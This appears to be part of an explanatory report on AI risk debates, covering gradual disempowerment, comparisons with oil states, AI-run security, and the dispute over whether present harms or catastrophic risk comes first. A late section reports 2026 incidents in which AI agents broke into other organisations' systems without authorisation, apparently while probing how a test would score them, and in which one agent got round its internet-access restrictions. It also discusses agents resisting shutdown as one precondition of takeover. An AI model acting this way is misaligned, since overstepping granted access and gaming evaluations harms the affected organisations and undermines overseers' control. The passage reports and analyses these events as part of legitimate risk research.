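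Researchers disagree about how much oil harms democracy. Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make governments more authoritarian. Andersen and Ross (2014) re-examined that analysis and found that oil did hinder transitions to democracy after the 1970s, when many governments had taken control of their oil industries from foreign companies. If they are right, who receives the income matters a great deal. Most AI income currently goes to private companies, so the comparison with oil fits best where a government owns the AI or can easily tax it.

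Norway had been a stable democracy with little corruption for decades before it found oil. It put much of the income into a public fund that was worth over $300,000 per resident when Drago and Laine wrote. They also cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries that already had fairly strong democracies avoided this. Today's rich democracies would therefore be better prepared for AI than the typical oil state was for oil. But Norway doesn't show how a democracy would cope if it did not need its people at all, because most Norwegian adults kept working and paying taxes.

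Oman and Equatorial Guinea, both dictatorships, each earned a little over $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Eibl and Hertog (2023) explain such differences by the threats that rulers faced. A ruler who feared a revolt had reason to spend oil money on clinics. Drago and Laine, who draw on this work, doubt that the same fear would protect people from an AI-rich government, which could detect a revolt early and withdraw the clinics once it felt safe.

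Other groups also show that being useful and having influence don't always go together. Enslaved people in the American South did work that their owners depended on, but had no political rights. In Qatar, foreign workers do most of the work but cannot vote, while the small minority of citizens lives comfortably. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, yet governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote in large numbers. Perhaps everyone could keep their influence without being economically useful, but pensioners live among workers who pay for their pensions and expect to need one too, and nobody knows whether the arrangement would survive without those workers.

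The comparison with oil also assumes that AI earns its owners large profits. If many companies sold similar systems, competition would lower prices and pass most of the benefit to customers. This would weaken the owners but help only customers who still had money.

### Rule by a few, or control by nobody

"Disempowerment" can mean that a few people control the AI systems and exclude everyone else, or that even the owners lose control. Drago and Laine mainly describe rule by a few, because they expect people to remain in charge of the powerful companies and states for at least a while. Kulveit and colleagues think power could then pass from the owners to the AI systems.

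In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, compared the owners to the English aristocracy. The aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but most of the wealth it created went to others. Kings with absolute power also became figureheads. The comparison shows that owning wealth now does not guarantee a share of the wealth created later. However, the aristocrats lost out to other people, so the comparison doesn't explain how all people could lose out to machines.

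In a forum discussion of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, a commenter asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power. If people own every company, they also own the profits, however little they work. Kulveit and colleagues replied that some AI systems may effectively own themselves. Suppose people start with 90% of all capital and self-owning AI firms with 10%. People spend some of their returns, so their capital grows by 5% a year, while the AI firms reinvest everything and grow by 15%. After 30 years, people own only 37% of the total, though their wealth has more than quadrupled. That would be relative disempowerment, and a law against AI systems owning assets would prevent it if governments could enforce it.

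Shareholders could also keep their money and lose control. An owner who accepts every recommendation from his company's software because he can't judge them has an income but little influence. He can still sell his shares or order the company to stop, but only if he notices a reason to.

### Which outcomes would be existential catastrophes?

Kulveit and colleagues count even the relative version as an existential catastrophe if it is permanent. Living standards need not fall, but humanity would lose the ability to use the world's resources for its own purposes. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks that even if every AI system served its user and developer, people would hand over more and more power and would be unlikely to survive for long afterwards. Drago and Laine avoid arguing about extinction. In a discussion of *The Intelligence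 Curse*, one of them said that "merely catastrophic risks" were enough to justify the work they recommend.

Rule by a few is harder to classify. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a scale of human agency to measure people's influence, but leaves open how they share it. If a thousand people decided everything for eight billion others, humanity would still be in control in one sense, although almost nobody would have any say. Ord's concept of an unrecoverable dystopia would cover such a regime if it were terrible and permanent. If it were permanent but comfortable, someone who values self-government for its own sake may still call it a catastrophe, while someone who cares only about how well people live may not.

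*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post, uses a similar point to defend handing over control: people are often selfish and incompetent, so well-designed AI might make better decisions and even give people more effective control over their circumstances. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats all delegation as a loss. But if the AI's values were slightly wrong, people might be unable to regain control of those decisions.

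Any claim that people would lose their influence permanently needs its own argument. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, argues that people who rely on AI will gradually lose skills such as critical thinking and decision-making. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, describes a political process in which public debate comes to look slow and emotional, officials delegate more decisions to AI, people forget how to make those decisions, and eventually nobody can challenge the system. Citizens can still vote, but their votes no longer change much. However, people can relearn lost skills if they have time, teachers and a reason to, so deskilling by itself explains a long dependence better than a permanent one.

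### Jedlička's critique

Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, describe a society that barely reacts as it heads towards disaster. The feedback loops they describe only make matters worse, but he expects other loops to slow the process down. For example, layoffs could lead to protests, and protests to laws that restrict layoffs, which would slow automation.

The political effect of a layoff depends less on whether AI caused it than on whether the public blames AI, just as a sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Jedlička thinks such beliefs could divide society into "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence because of it.

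Jedlička points to earlier revolts against machines. The Luddites, English textile workers, destroyed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830 to 1834. The Luddites lost because the government sent thousands of soldiers and made machine-breaking punishable by death. The Swing rioters did better, and the historians Hobsbawm and Rudé, whom Jedlička cites, judged that threshing machines did not return on the old scale. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. American screenwriters, for example, went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on the use of AI.

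He also expects countries to differ. The European Union has traditionally protected workers and regulated markets, China's Communist Party tightly controls companies and public debate, and American policy has relied heavily on voluntary measures. Several different outcomes are therefore more likely than a single, worldwide loss of influence. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that competition will force cautious countries to copy reckless ones. That reply is strongest for weapons and exports, and weaker for schools, courts and care homes, where a country can keep human staff without immediately losing to a rival.

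Jedlička overstates how passive people are in the original argument. Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation, taxes and stronger democratic institutions, and think people can still change course. But they say much less about who would fight for such measures, so that part of his criticism is fair. A commenter on their paper made the same point more bluntly, asking what would stop a politician from winning an election by saying that everyone was starving while the economy served machines.

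### The social singularity

Jedlička proposes that society might change abruptly before the technology does. He calls this a "social singularity", a break in social life that happens because people expect a technological singularity, whether or not one arrives. People may start behaving as if superintelligence were inevitable, and their reaction may change how companies develop AI or how governments control it.

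Belief in a coming technological singularity could prevent it. If enough voters believed that machines would soon make them powerless, they might elect a government that stopped the research. The same belief could also speed up the research, for instance if two governments each feared that the other would build such machines first. And a failed revolt could strengthen the people it targeted.

Jedlička counts a reaction as a social singularity only if it is strong enough to redirect AI development, its use or its regulation, so protests alone do not qualify. The local opposition to American data centres would probably not qualify if the companies built elsewhere. He doesn't say how large a change would be enough, and he thinks the timing of such upheavals is very hard to predict, so his concept is more useful for imagining possible futures than for forecasting one. He also concedes that gradual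 disempowerment could continue for a long time, much as Kulveit and colleagues describe, before a revolt interrupted it.

### Could AI-run security defeat resistance?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the threat of revolt could weaken if AI did the work of the police and the army. A ruler who relies on human soldiers risks a coup if he mistreats their families, and the soldiers can refuse orders. In the Philippines in 1986, troops refused to attack crowds protesting against President Marcos, and he fled the country. Chenoweth and Stephan (2011) found in *Why Civil Resistance Works* that resistance campaigns were much more likely to succeed when members of the security forces changed sides.

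Suppose a ruler needs 10,000 soldiers to hold his capital. If 1,000 of them refuse to shoot, the others may follow. With autonomous drones he may need only 100 technicians, whom he can pay very well and watch closely. AI surveillance may also let him arrest protest organisers before a crowd forms.

Some evidence supports the argument about surveillance. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja and colleagues (2023) found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protests. But people still ran the Chinese police, so the study could not show whether a government could do without human officers.

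The order in which AI replaces different workers may decide whether most people lose their influence. If office workers lose their jobs long before AI replaces soldiers, many people will be angry while the soldiers facing them are still their sons and cousins. Jedlička's objection is convincing for that period, but much less so once a government can suppress a revolt without many people's help. Oman's example is also less reassuring then, because a ruler who no longer fears a revolt has one less reason to pay for clinics.

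### Would loyal AI advisers help?

AI might also help people protect their influence. An honest AI adviser as capable as the insurer's could warn Ana that the town was becoming too dependent on one company and help her organise the other former handlers. In the online discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors replied that even perfectly loyal advisers might not solve collective-action problems, in which each person acts sensibly but everyone ends up worse off.

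The example was an arms race between neighbouring territories that each have an AI diplomat. Better diplomats might find a treaty that human negotiators would miss, but they might also invent more elaborate threats and commitments that rule a treaty out. The co-author was not certain, and thought the central question was whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter together. Unequal access makes the problem worse, because the insurer could afford thousands of advisers for every one of Ana's.

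*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could deal with gradual problems as they appear, whereas a coup or an AI takeover might become obvious only when it was too late. Its guess is that the gradual scenario is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, is far more worried. He personally puts the chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AGI and dies out as a result at about 50%.

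People may not use the extra time that a slow process gives them. Climate change has been gradual and visible for decades, but governments have acted slowly, partly because fossil fuels are useful. AI that improves services at every step could be even harder to give up.

### Tests so far

The largest relevant data set concerns individuals rather than institutions. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used an automated, privacy-preserving method to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for exchanges that could distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgements or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

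Problems were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Some users asked Claude to write entire romantic exchanges and apparently sent the messages word for word. A few later regretted it and made comments such as "it wasn't me". Users gave above-average ratings to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, so a company that trains its models to please users could make the problem worse. Such conversations also became more common in feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell why, and the mix of people sending feedback may have changed.

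Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, who wrote the study with two Anthropic employees, also co-wrote the original paper on gradual disempowerment. All four suggest a link between the study's subject and gradual disempowerment. People working with AI may outcompete people working alone, and if the AI pulls their work away from their own values, the economy and culture will slowly drift in the same direction. The conversations don't test this, because they don't show what happened to the users' employers, votes or communities. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) adds a formal argument that a system which can only give advice gains power as its user stops questioning it.

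*Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (2025) formally models how economic power could pass to a few owners of AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) derives an index of workers' economic power that falls increasingly fast as AGI moves from helping workers to replacing them. Such models can show what would follow if AGI made labour redundant and its owners kept the proceeds, but not whether voters would let them do so.

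Researchers also lack an agreed way to measure the process. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for military systems alone. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, another forum post, questions whether institutions currently serve people as well as Kulveit and colleagues assume. If they don't, people may already be too poorly informed to notice a decline and correct it.

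Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of national income (separately from the shares of labour and capital), the complexity of new laws, and the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems make. The last figure would be particularly hard to collect, because a director who signs whatever her software recommends would still be recorded as the person who made the decision.

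## Why do some researchers keep present harms and catastrophic risk apart?

Two groups of researchers keep the subjects apart, each giving priority to a different one. The first prioritises catastrophe because it would be irreversible and so many lives depend on preventing it. The second prioritises present harms because people already suffer them, and it suspects that talk of superintelligence helps the companies responsible. The first group's calculations depend on disputed assumptions about the far future, unless the risk this century is high. The second group often claims that fear of catastrophe distracts people from present harms. Surveys give this claim little support, but they can't show whether it is true of funding or law.

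### Why put catastrophe first?

In the 2019 talk *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, Ord starts from how long humanity could last. Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, enough for millions of generations, so an early extinction would mean the loss of far more lives than any disaster from which people recover. It would also be irreversible. The Dutch government could at least pay the families it had wrongly accused, but after an extinction nobody would be left to compensate or to learn from the mistake.

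Bostrom, in *Astronomical Waste*, uses similar reasoning to rank safety above progress. He thinks each year's delay in developing very advanced technology is an enormous loss, because people who could have lived good lives never will. But he thinks it matters more to improve the chance that humanity develops the technology at all. If humanity has a billion years ahead of it, raising the chance of extinction by one percentage point is as bad as a delay of ten million years.

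Ord also thinks too few people work on the problem. He has observed that humanity spends less on preventing existential catastrophe than on ice cream, according to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020). If so, an extra million dollars should achieve more there than in a field that already has more funding. This argument is weaker for AI than it was in 2020, since AI safety now has government institutes and large donors.

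Ord favours a portfolio of causes rather than having everyone work on catastrophe. The proceeds of *The Precipice* go to organisations concerned with the long-term future, but he donates to global health from his own income. He also gives reasons for preventing catastrophe that don't depend on future people, such as the deaths of everybody alive at the time and a debt to the generations who built civilisation.

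### The arithmetic and its assumptions

An expected value is the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, examines Bostrom's best-known example. Suppose a billion people live on Earth at any one time, for a billion years, and each lives for a century. That makes 10^16 lives. Lowering the chance of extinction by one-millionth of a percentage point then saves a hundred million lives in expectation:

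10^16 lives × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives

An example shows how much depends on what happens later. Suppose a million dollars lowers the chance of extinction this century by one in a billion, a figure invented here because nobody knows the real one. With today's population of eight billion, that would save eight lives on average. The charity evaluator GiveWell has estimated that $5,000 spent on malaria nets could save a life, so the same million spent on nets could save about 200.

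| Assumption | Expected lives saved by a million dollars |
|---|---|
| If humanity survives this century, it lasts a billion years | 80 million |
| After this century, the risk falls to one in a million per century | About 8 million |
| The risk stays at one in six in every century | 48 |
| Only people alive today count | 8 |
| The money buys malaria nets instead | 200 |

The third row is so low because, if humanity survives this century, it can expect only about five more. Thorstad shows in *High Risk, Low Reward* that if every century is equally dangerous and equally valuable, reducing this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth *f* times the value of one century, so even removing the risk completely would be worth only one century of human life. If each century is better than the last, reducing the risk is worth more, but that value falls as the risk per century rises. Someone who thinks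 the world is very dangerous and will stay that way therefore has less reason to put catastrophe first.

Ord avoids this problem by expecting something like the second row. He thinks humanity can't survive many centuries at the present level of risk, so it will either make itself safe or destroy itself, and he sees no major obstacle to safety. Thorstad calls this the "time of perils" hypothesis and thinks it is probably false. Ord is right that a very long future requires the risk to fall, but that isn't evidence that it will, and new technologies could keep bringing new dangers.

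Thorstad also lists several moral assumptions that a critic could reject. The critic might deny that creating more happy people is valuable in itself, or argue that it is wrong to gamble large sums on tiny probabilities. Some philosophers hold that present duties, such as repairing past injustices, come before benefits to people in the far future.

The dispute over whether to put AI catastrophe ahead of present harms is mostly about how likely catastrophe is, and only secondarily about how much future generations matter. According to *Critical review of The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six, and the chance of one from unaligned AI at about one in ten. If every such catastrophe meant extinction, a one-in-ten chance would mean 800 million expected deaths among people alive today, so the weight given to future generations would matter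 little. At one in a million, the figure would be 8,000, and the case for putting catastrophe first would rest almost entirely on people who don't exist yet.

The probability of catastrophe is a personal judgement, and Ord says he doesn't expect every reader of his book to arrive at the same figures. This makes precise rankings of causes unreliable but, as Bostrom argues, it doesn't make the risk negligible. In 2023, an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to that editorial, objects to pushing the subject aside in favour of immediate risks.

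### Why put present harms first?

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argue for putting present harms first in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They point to wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that helps employers underpay their staff. These harms have identifiable victims, and people often know what would help. Police can stop arresting people based on a face match alone, for example. Nobody can yet say with confidence which measures would control a superintelligence.

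Another argument is based on rights. A mother whom the tax authority has wrongly accused of fraud has a claim against it today, and the possibility that trillions of people will live later doesn't weaken that claim. Someone who holds this view can accept Bostrom's calculation in full and still think that the authority must correct its mistake first.

A harm can be well documented without being large. Researchers can count wrongful arrests because they keep happening. Nobody could document human extinction, so if only documented harms deserved priority, preventing extinction never would, however likely it became.

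This group also usually treats some speculative harms as documented. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, sorts risks into an observable level, which includes lost jobs, and a speculative level, which includes misaligned superintelligence. But the evidence his table gives for the observable level, more than 300 million jobs "at risk", is a forecast. The payroll studies show slower hiring of young people in some occupations, and how much of it AI has caused is still in dispute. Neither the permanent exclusion of most workers nor a takeover has been observed, and taking Restrepo's or Trammell and Patel's models seriously already means accepting some speculation about advanced AI.

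### Whom does talk of superintelligence help?

Hanna and Bender think AI companies talk about extinction because it draws regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios and away from the companies' current conduct. In 2023 hundreds of industry leaders signed a statement by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That summer AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, which Hanna and Bender call "toothless".

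In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that seven overlapping movements drive the race to build AGI, and that these movements inherited ideas from twentieth-century eugenics, including its ranking of people by intelligence. The acronym stands for the seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In their view, people who promise paradise through AGI and people who fear extinction share a world view, and both make AGI seem like the most important subject.

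Gebru and Torres's historical argument can explain why rich donors found the subject attractive, but it doesn't show whether AGI would be dangerous. Some of the best-known people who fear it, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, built their careers in ordinary academic research. Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on anybody's ancestry or motives. Engineers test a bridge or a drug for a defined purpose, so nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything. Gebru and Torres would rather people built narrower systems, and many researchers who worry about takeover would agree.

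California's bill SB 1047 is a useful test of the claim about companies' motives. It would have required safety tests for the most powerful models and made developers liable for catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) present the bill as a sign of how far fear of extinction has shaped policy. But OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it, although the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the extinction statement a year earlier. The companies' opposition fits the suspicion that some executives' warnings were partly for show. It fits much less well with the idea that the companies wanted regulators to concentrate on extinction, because they opposed a legislature's attempt to do that.

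Bareis and colleagues also reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found many bold claims with little support, many authors who described AI as if it were a person with motives, and little about infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. Their search ended in September 2024 and left out preprints and laboratory reports, where much of the technical research appears. The review is good evidence that part of the academic literature is poorly argued, but this does not mean that the risk is unreal.

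Some of the critics' technical claims have also held up poorly. Hanna and Bender denied that language models could reason and compared them to enormous Magic 8 Balls, toys that give random answers to questions. That is very hard to reconcile with systems that now carry out much of Anthropic's research under supervision. El Louadi's claim that nobody has observed sustained self-improvement without human direction is better supported. It was true in November 2025 and, judging by the figures Anthropic has published, it still is.

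### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a more moderate position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to change society a great deal. They expect the change to take decades because inventing a method, turning it into a useful product and reorganising work around that product are separate steps. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned the buildings and the work, which took about forty years.

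They also distinguish intelligence from power. A very capable system can do only as much damage as its access allows, and they think organisations will withhold access until a system has proved reliable in less important tasks. Familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and strict limits on permissions should then keep people in control. They regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative and don't want policy built around it. If they are right, the more important dangers are inequality, lost jobs in particular occupations, concentrated power and weaker democracy.

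In one of their examples, someone asks a model to write a persuasive email, and the model doesn't have the information to distinguish marketing from fraud. Training the model to behave well doesn't solve this, so they would put more effort into spam filters and other defences at the receiving end.

The evidence since then is mixed. The employment gap for young workers in exposed occupations has grown gradually while models improved very quickly, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. Their expectation that organisations would be careful about access looks weaker after the agent incidents of 2026.

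### AlgorithmWatch's position

AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decisions, says it takes long-term risks seriously but rejects focusing only on AGI. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) explain why in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They complain that people treat AGI as inevitable and then ask only how to align it, when citizens could also ask whether they want it and who should be allowed to build it. They object to probabilities that look scientific but come from polling experts about something that has never happened. They also think formal calculations give more weight to things that are easy to count, such as future lives, than to dignity and justice.

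Their most interesting argument accepts the catastrophists' goal of preventing catastrophe. Human rights violations could weaken democracy, a weak democracy could fail to cooperate with other countries, and this could leave everyone unable to deal with an existential threat. They think this route to collapse is about as plausible as misaligned AI, and that longtermists neglect it because it has more steps and is harder to model. They admit this would need empirical research. As with Bales's polycrisis model, the overall risk depends on several uncertain links.

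Loi and colleagues say that present and long-term work could in theory inform each other, but they go too far in claiming that longtermists can't treat present harms as comparably important without giving up their method. The table above uses only expected values, and malaria nets still win in two of its four comparisons. The assumption of a very long and safe future makes catastrophe dominate, and a careful longtermist can doubt that assumption while still comparing expected values. The criticism works better against people who make the assumption without defending it.

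AlgorithmWatch does much the same work as other groups that defend people's rights today. It develops ways to assess how AI systems affect fundamental rights, and it investigates discrimination, election misinformation and the working conditions of people who train AI. It hopes this work will also create institutions that can handle whatever comes later.

### Does catastrophe distract people?

"Distraction" could mean that fear of catastrophe takes away the public's attention, donors' money or lawmakers' time. These could easily have different answers.

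Only the effect on the public's attention has been tested in a large experiment. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three preregistered online experiments in 2024 with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons, balanced for gender and ideology. Participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI's existential threat, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of the *New York Times* to keep them consistent. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the last two experiments, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

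Headlines about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing them, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They had no consistent effect on concern about immediate harms:

| Rating of immediate harms after existential headlines | First result | Result in the June study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12, not significant after correction |
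| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May), just short of significance after correction | +0.11, no clear effect |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May), not significant after correction | +0.07, no clear effect |

The correction accounts for the number of hypotheses, since testing dozens will produce some effects by chance. The fall of 0.42 is the only sign of distraction here, and it didn't reappear in the larger study. People in the June study also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

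This is good evidence against a strong and immediate effect on public opinion. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post that cites the experiments, concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true", but the evidence doesn't justify that conclusion. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich announcement, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present problems. The experiments tested exposure to five headlines rather than years of news coverage. Participants could also rate both dangers highly, whereas editors have to choose which stories get limited front-page space.

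People who fear extinction may have more trouble holding the public's attention than their critics do. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose more when the message was about lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health than when it was about extinction. They think this is because people avoid thoughts of death and struggle to imagine exponential growth.

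### Money and law

A person can worry about both present harms and catastrophic risk, but a foundation that spends a dollar on alignment can't also spend it on legal aid. It is hard to know where that dollar would otherwise have gone. Krakovna (2018), in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, argued that donors such as Open Philanthropy cared specifically about advanced AI and would not have funded work on algorithmic bias instead. She described the funding as two growing pies with little overlap. In reply, Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research.

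The large sum doesn't show that anybody else lost money. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased systems, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, a few months after the extinction statement. In November 2023 ten American foundations announced over $200 million for work that mostly concerned present harms. But these are private donors with their own interests. A trade-off is more likely in government, where a minister who sets up an institute for advanced AI draws on the same budget as the labour inspectorate, and where a few officials may handle all AI issues.

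The legal record gives each side something. The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 held four round tables on risk, and three were about misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control. Only one was about harms to society such as bias. But President Biden's executive order, issued the same week, covered discrimination, privacy, fraud and workers' rights as well as dangerous capabilities. When President Trump revoked it in January 2025, both sets of protections went together. In the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he signed laws against sexual and political deepfakes. So far there is little sign that legislators drop one subject when they take up the other. (When the laws take effect is another matter, which a later section covers.)

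A well-placed adviser can change a bill without changing voters' minds, so survey experiments can't detect the kind of influence that worries Loi and colleagues most. They report that a fellowship run by Open Philanthropy placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and that Heinrich became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The example shows that Katz had access to a lawmaker, but not what effect that access had. To show that such advice distracts from present harms, a researcher would need to find that it led lawmakers to weaken or postpone measures against them. Successive drafts of bills, lobbying records and officials' diaries might show this, but nobody seems to have examined them systematically.

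### Is loss of control imaginary?

In early 2024 it was reasonable to think that AI development had moved away from the classic takeover scenario. Ord wrote in *The Precipice Revisited* that Bostrom's scenario did not directly apply to language models, because they produced text and were not inherently agents, i.e. systems that pursue goals by acting. He added that people would probably be able to turn them into agents, and people have since done so.

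In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking abilities. Neither company had authorised the attacks, and OpenAI took about a week to identify its agents as the likely source of the largest one. In September another OpenAI agent got round restrictions on its internet access during training. Unauthorised action by AI agents can no longer be called a fantasy, as Hanna and Bender called it when they dismissed the idea of machines "possibly going rogue".

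They were also dismissing a much bigger claim, that such machines could destroy humanity, and the incidents don't establish that. METR investigated the largest attack and thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them. Anthropic's tests were misconfigured, which is a different problem from an agent that knowingly defies its instructions. To take over, agents would also have to want lasting control, keep themselves running when people tried to shut them down, and overcome governments and armies. Breaking into a company's servers is evidence about some of the necessary abilities, but it provides much less evidence about the other requirements.

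How much the incidents should change someone's mind depends on their earlier estimate of the risk. Suppose events like these are three times as likely in a world where AI will eventually escape human control as in one where it won't. Someone who put the chance of such an escape at 10% should now put it at 25%, while someone who put it at 0.1% should now put it at about 0.3%. The first estimate was 100 times the second, and it is still about 83 times as high after both people update.

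Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably call the incidents ordinary security failures that call for better isolation and tighter permissions. Those remedies are probably the right place to start. But their confidence rested partly on organisations limiting access until systems had proved reliable, and in these incidents two of the industry's most safety-conscious companies let agents reach systems that should have been off limits. It has also become harder to argue that companies lose nothing by talking about catastrophe, since OpenAI responded to the September incident by announcing a pause in training its most capable models.

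### Different experts and different evidence

One argument for separation is that the two dangers require different skills, whichever is more serious. Investigating a benefits system takes statisticians, lawyers and people who know how the office works, and they look at records of what has already happened. Loss of control requires security engineers and machine-learning researchers, who build artificial tests and try to infer what a future system might do. Few people are good at both. Krakovna adds that the problems attract different people, since someone who cares most about social justice will probably choose to work on bias.

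The difference in available evidence is a strong argument for specialisation. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the flaw in the health-care algorithm because they had medical records for tens of thousands of patients, and a similar study of human extinction is impossible. If one committee demanded the same standard of proof from both fields, it would either ignore catastrophe or accept very weak claims about harm in hospitals.

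But specialisation doesn't determine which field deserves more money, and researchers' specialities don't divide neatly into present and future problems. Labour economists study both today's entry-level jobs and the wages that might follow AGI. Gradual disempowerment is a possible catastrophe, yet political scientists and historians probably know more about it than security engineers do. Interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its output, also matters for both current and future systems, as Krakovna pointed out in 2018. Karvonen and Marks reduced hiring bias in language models with a technique from interpretability research, much of which began as preparation for far more dangerous systems.

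## Why do other researchers treat them as one continuous problem?

Researchers who treat present harms and catastrophic risk as one problem argue that the two share technical causes, involve the same companies and raise similar questions about power. Many also think present harms make a catastrophe more likely. Each of these connections holds only in some cases, and the two research communities still mostly work separately.

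### Four dimensions instead of two labels

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh made an early case for connecting the subjects in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019). They thought it was a mistake to treat issues such as privacy and algorithmic bias as unrelated to the risk of superhuman AI. The policies and collaborations that researchers develop now could affect what happens later, so people who fear superhuman AI should care about today's issues too. For instance, a law that lets outsiders inspect hiring software might one day let them inspect far more capable AI. People who work on bias could in turn use the other group's forecasts and contingency plans.

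Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, question the labels themselves. Writers often use "near-term" for harms that are happening now and "long-term" for harms that need much more advanced AI, so the two terms aren't really opposites. Prunkl and Whittlestone replace them with four dimensions, each of which is a matter of degree:

- Capabilities: does the harm come from existing AI or from much more advanced systems?
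- Impacts: are the effects on society immediate, or do they reach far into the future?
- Certainty: how well do people understand the harm?
- Extremity: how large could it be?

Three harms show how the dimensions can come apart:

| | Biased health-care scores | Fewer first jobs for young people | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Simple prediction | Existing language models | Probably far beyond existing AI |
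| Impacts | Immediate, sometimes lifelong | Possibly decades of lower pay | Probably permanent |
| Certainty | Well documented | Decline documented, cause disputed | No precedent |
| Extremity | Severe for some patients | Moderate, for a large group | Severe for everyone |

Neither label fits the middle column well. The labels also make it easy to overlook the possibility that existing AI could do lasting damage, for instance if biased decisions made inequality much harder to reverse. Prunkl and Whittlestone think researchers have neglected this possibility because they associate long-lasting effects with advanced AI.

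Vague labels can also lead people to argue about the wrong thing. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni used a survey to show that experts did not expect superintelligence soon, and concluded that it was not a threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two sides really disagreed about whether anyone could usefully work on the problem yet.

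"Long-term" has since become misleading for another reason. Häggström (2024) points out in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that many forecasts of AI that could rival humanity have shortened from decades to a few years. A 25-year-old who misses out on a professional career today could still have a smaller pension in the 2060s, long after the date by which Clark expects AI to build its own successor.

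The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* recommends concentrating on the next 5 to 15 years. The effects of a new technology are hard to predict at first, and by the time they are obvious it is often too late to change them. Looking a decade ahead might avoid both difficulties.

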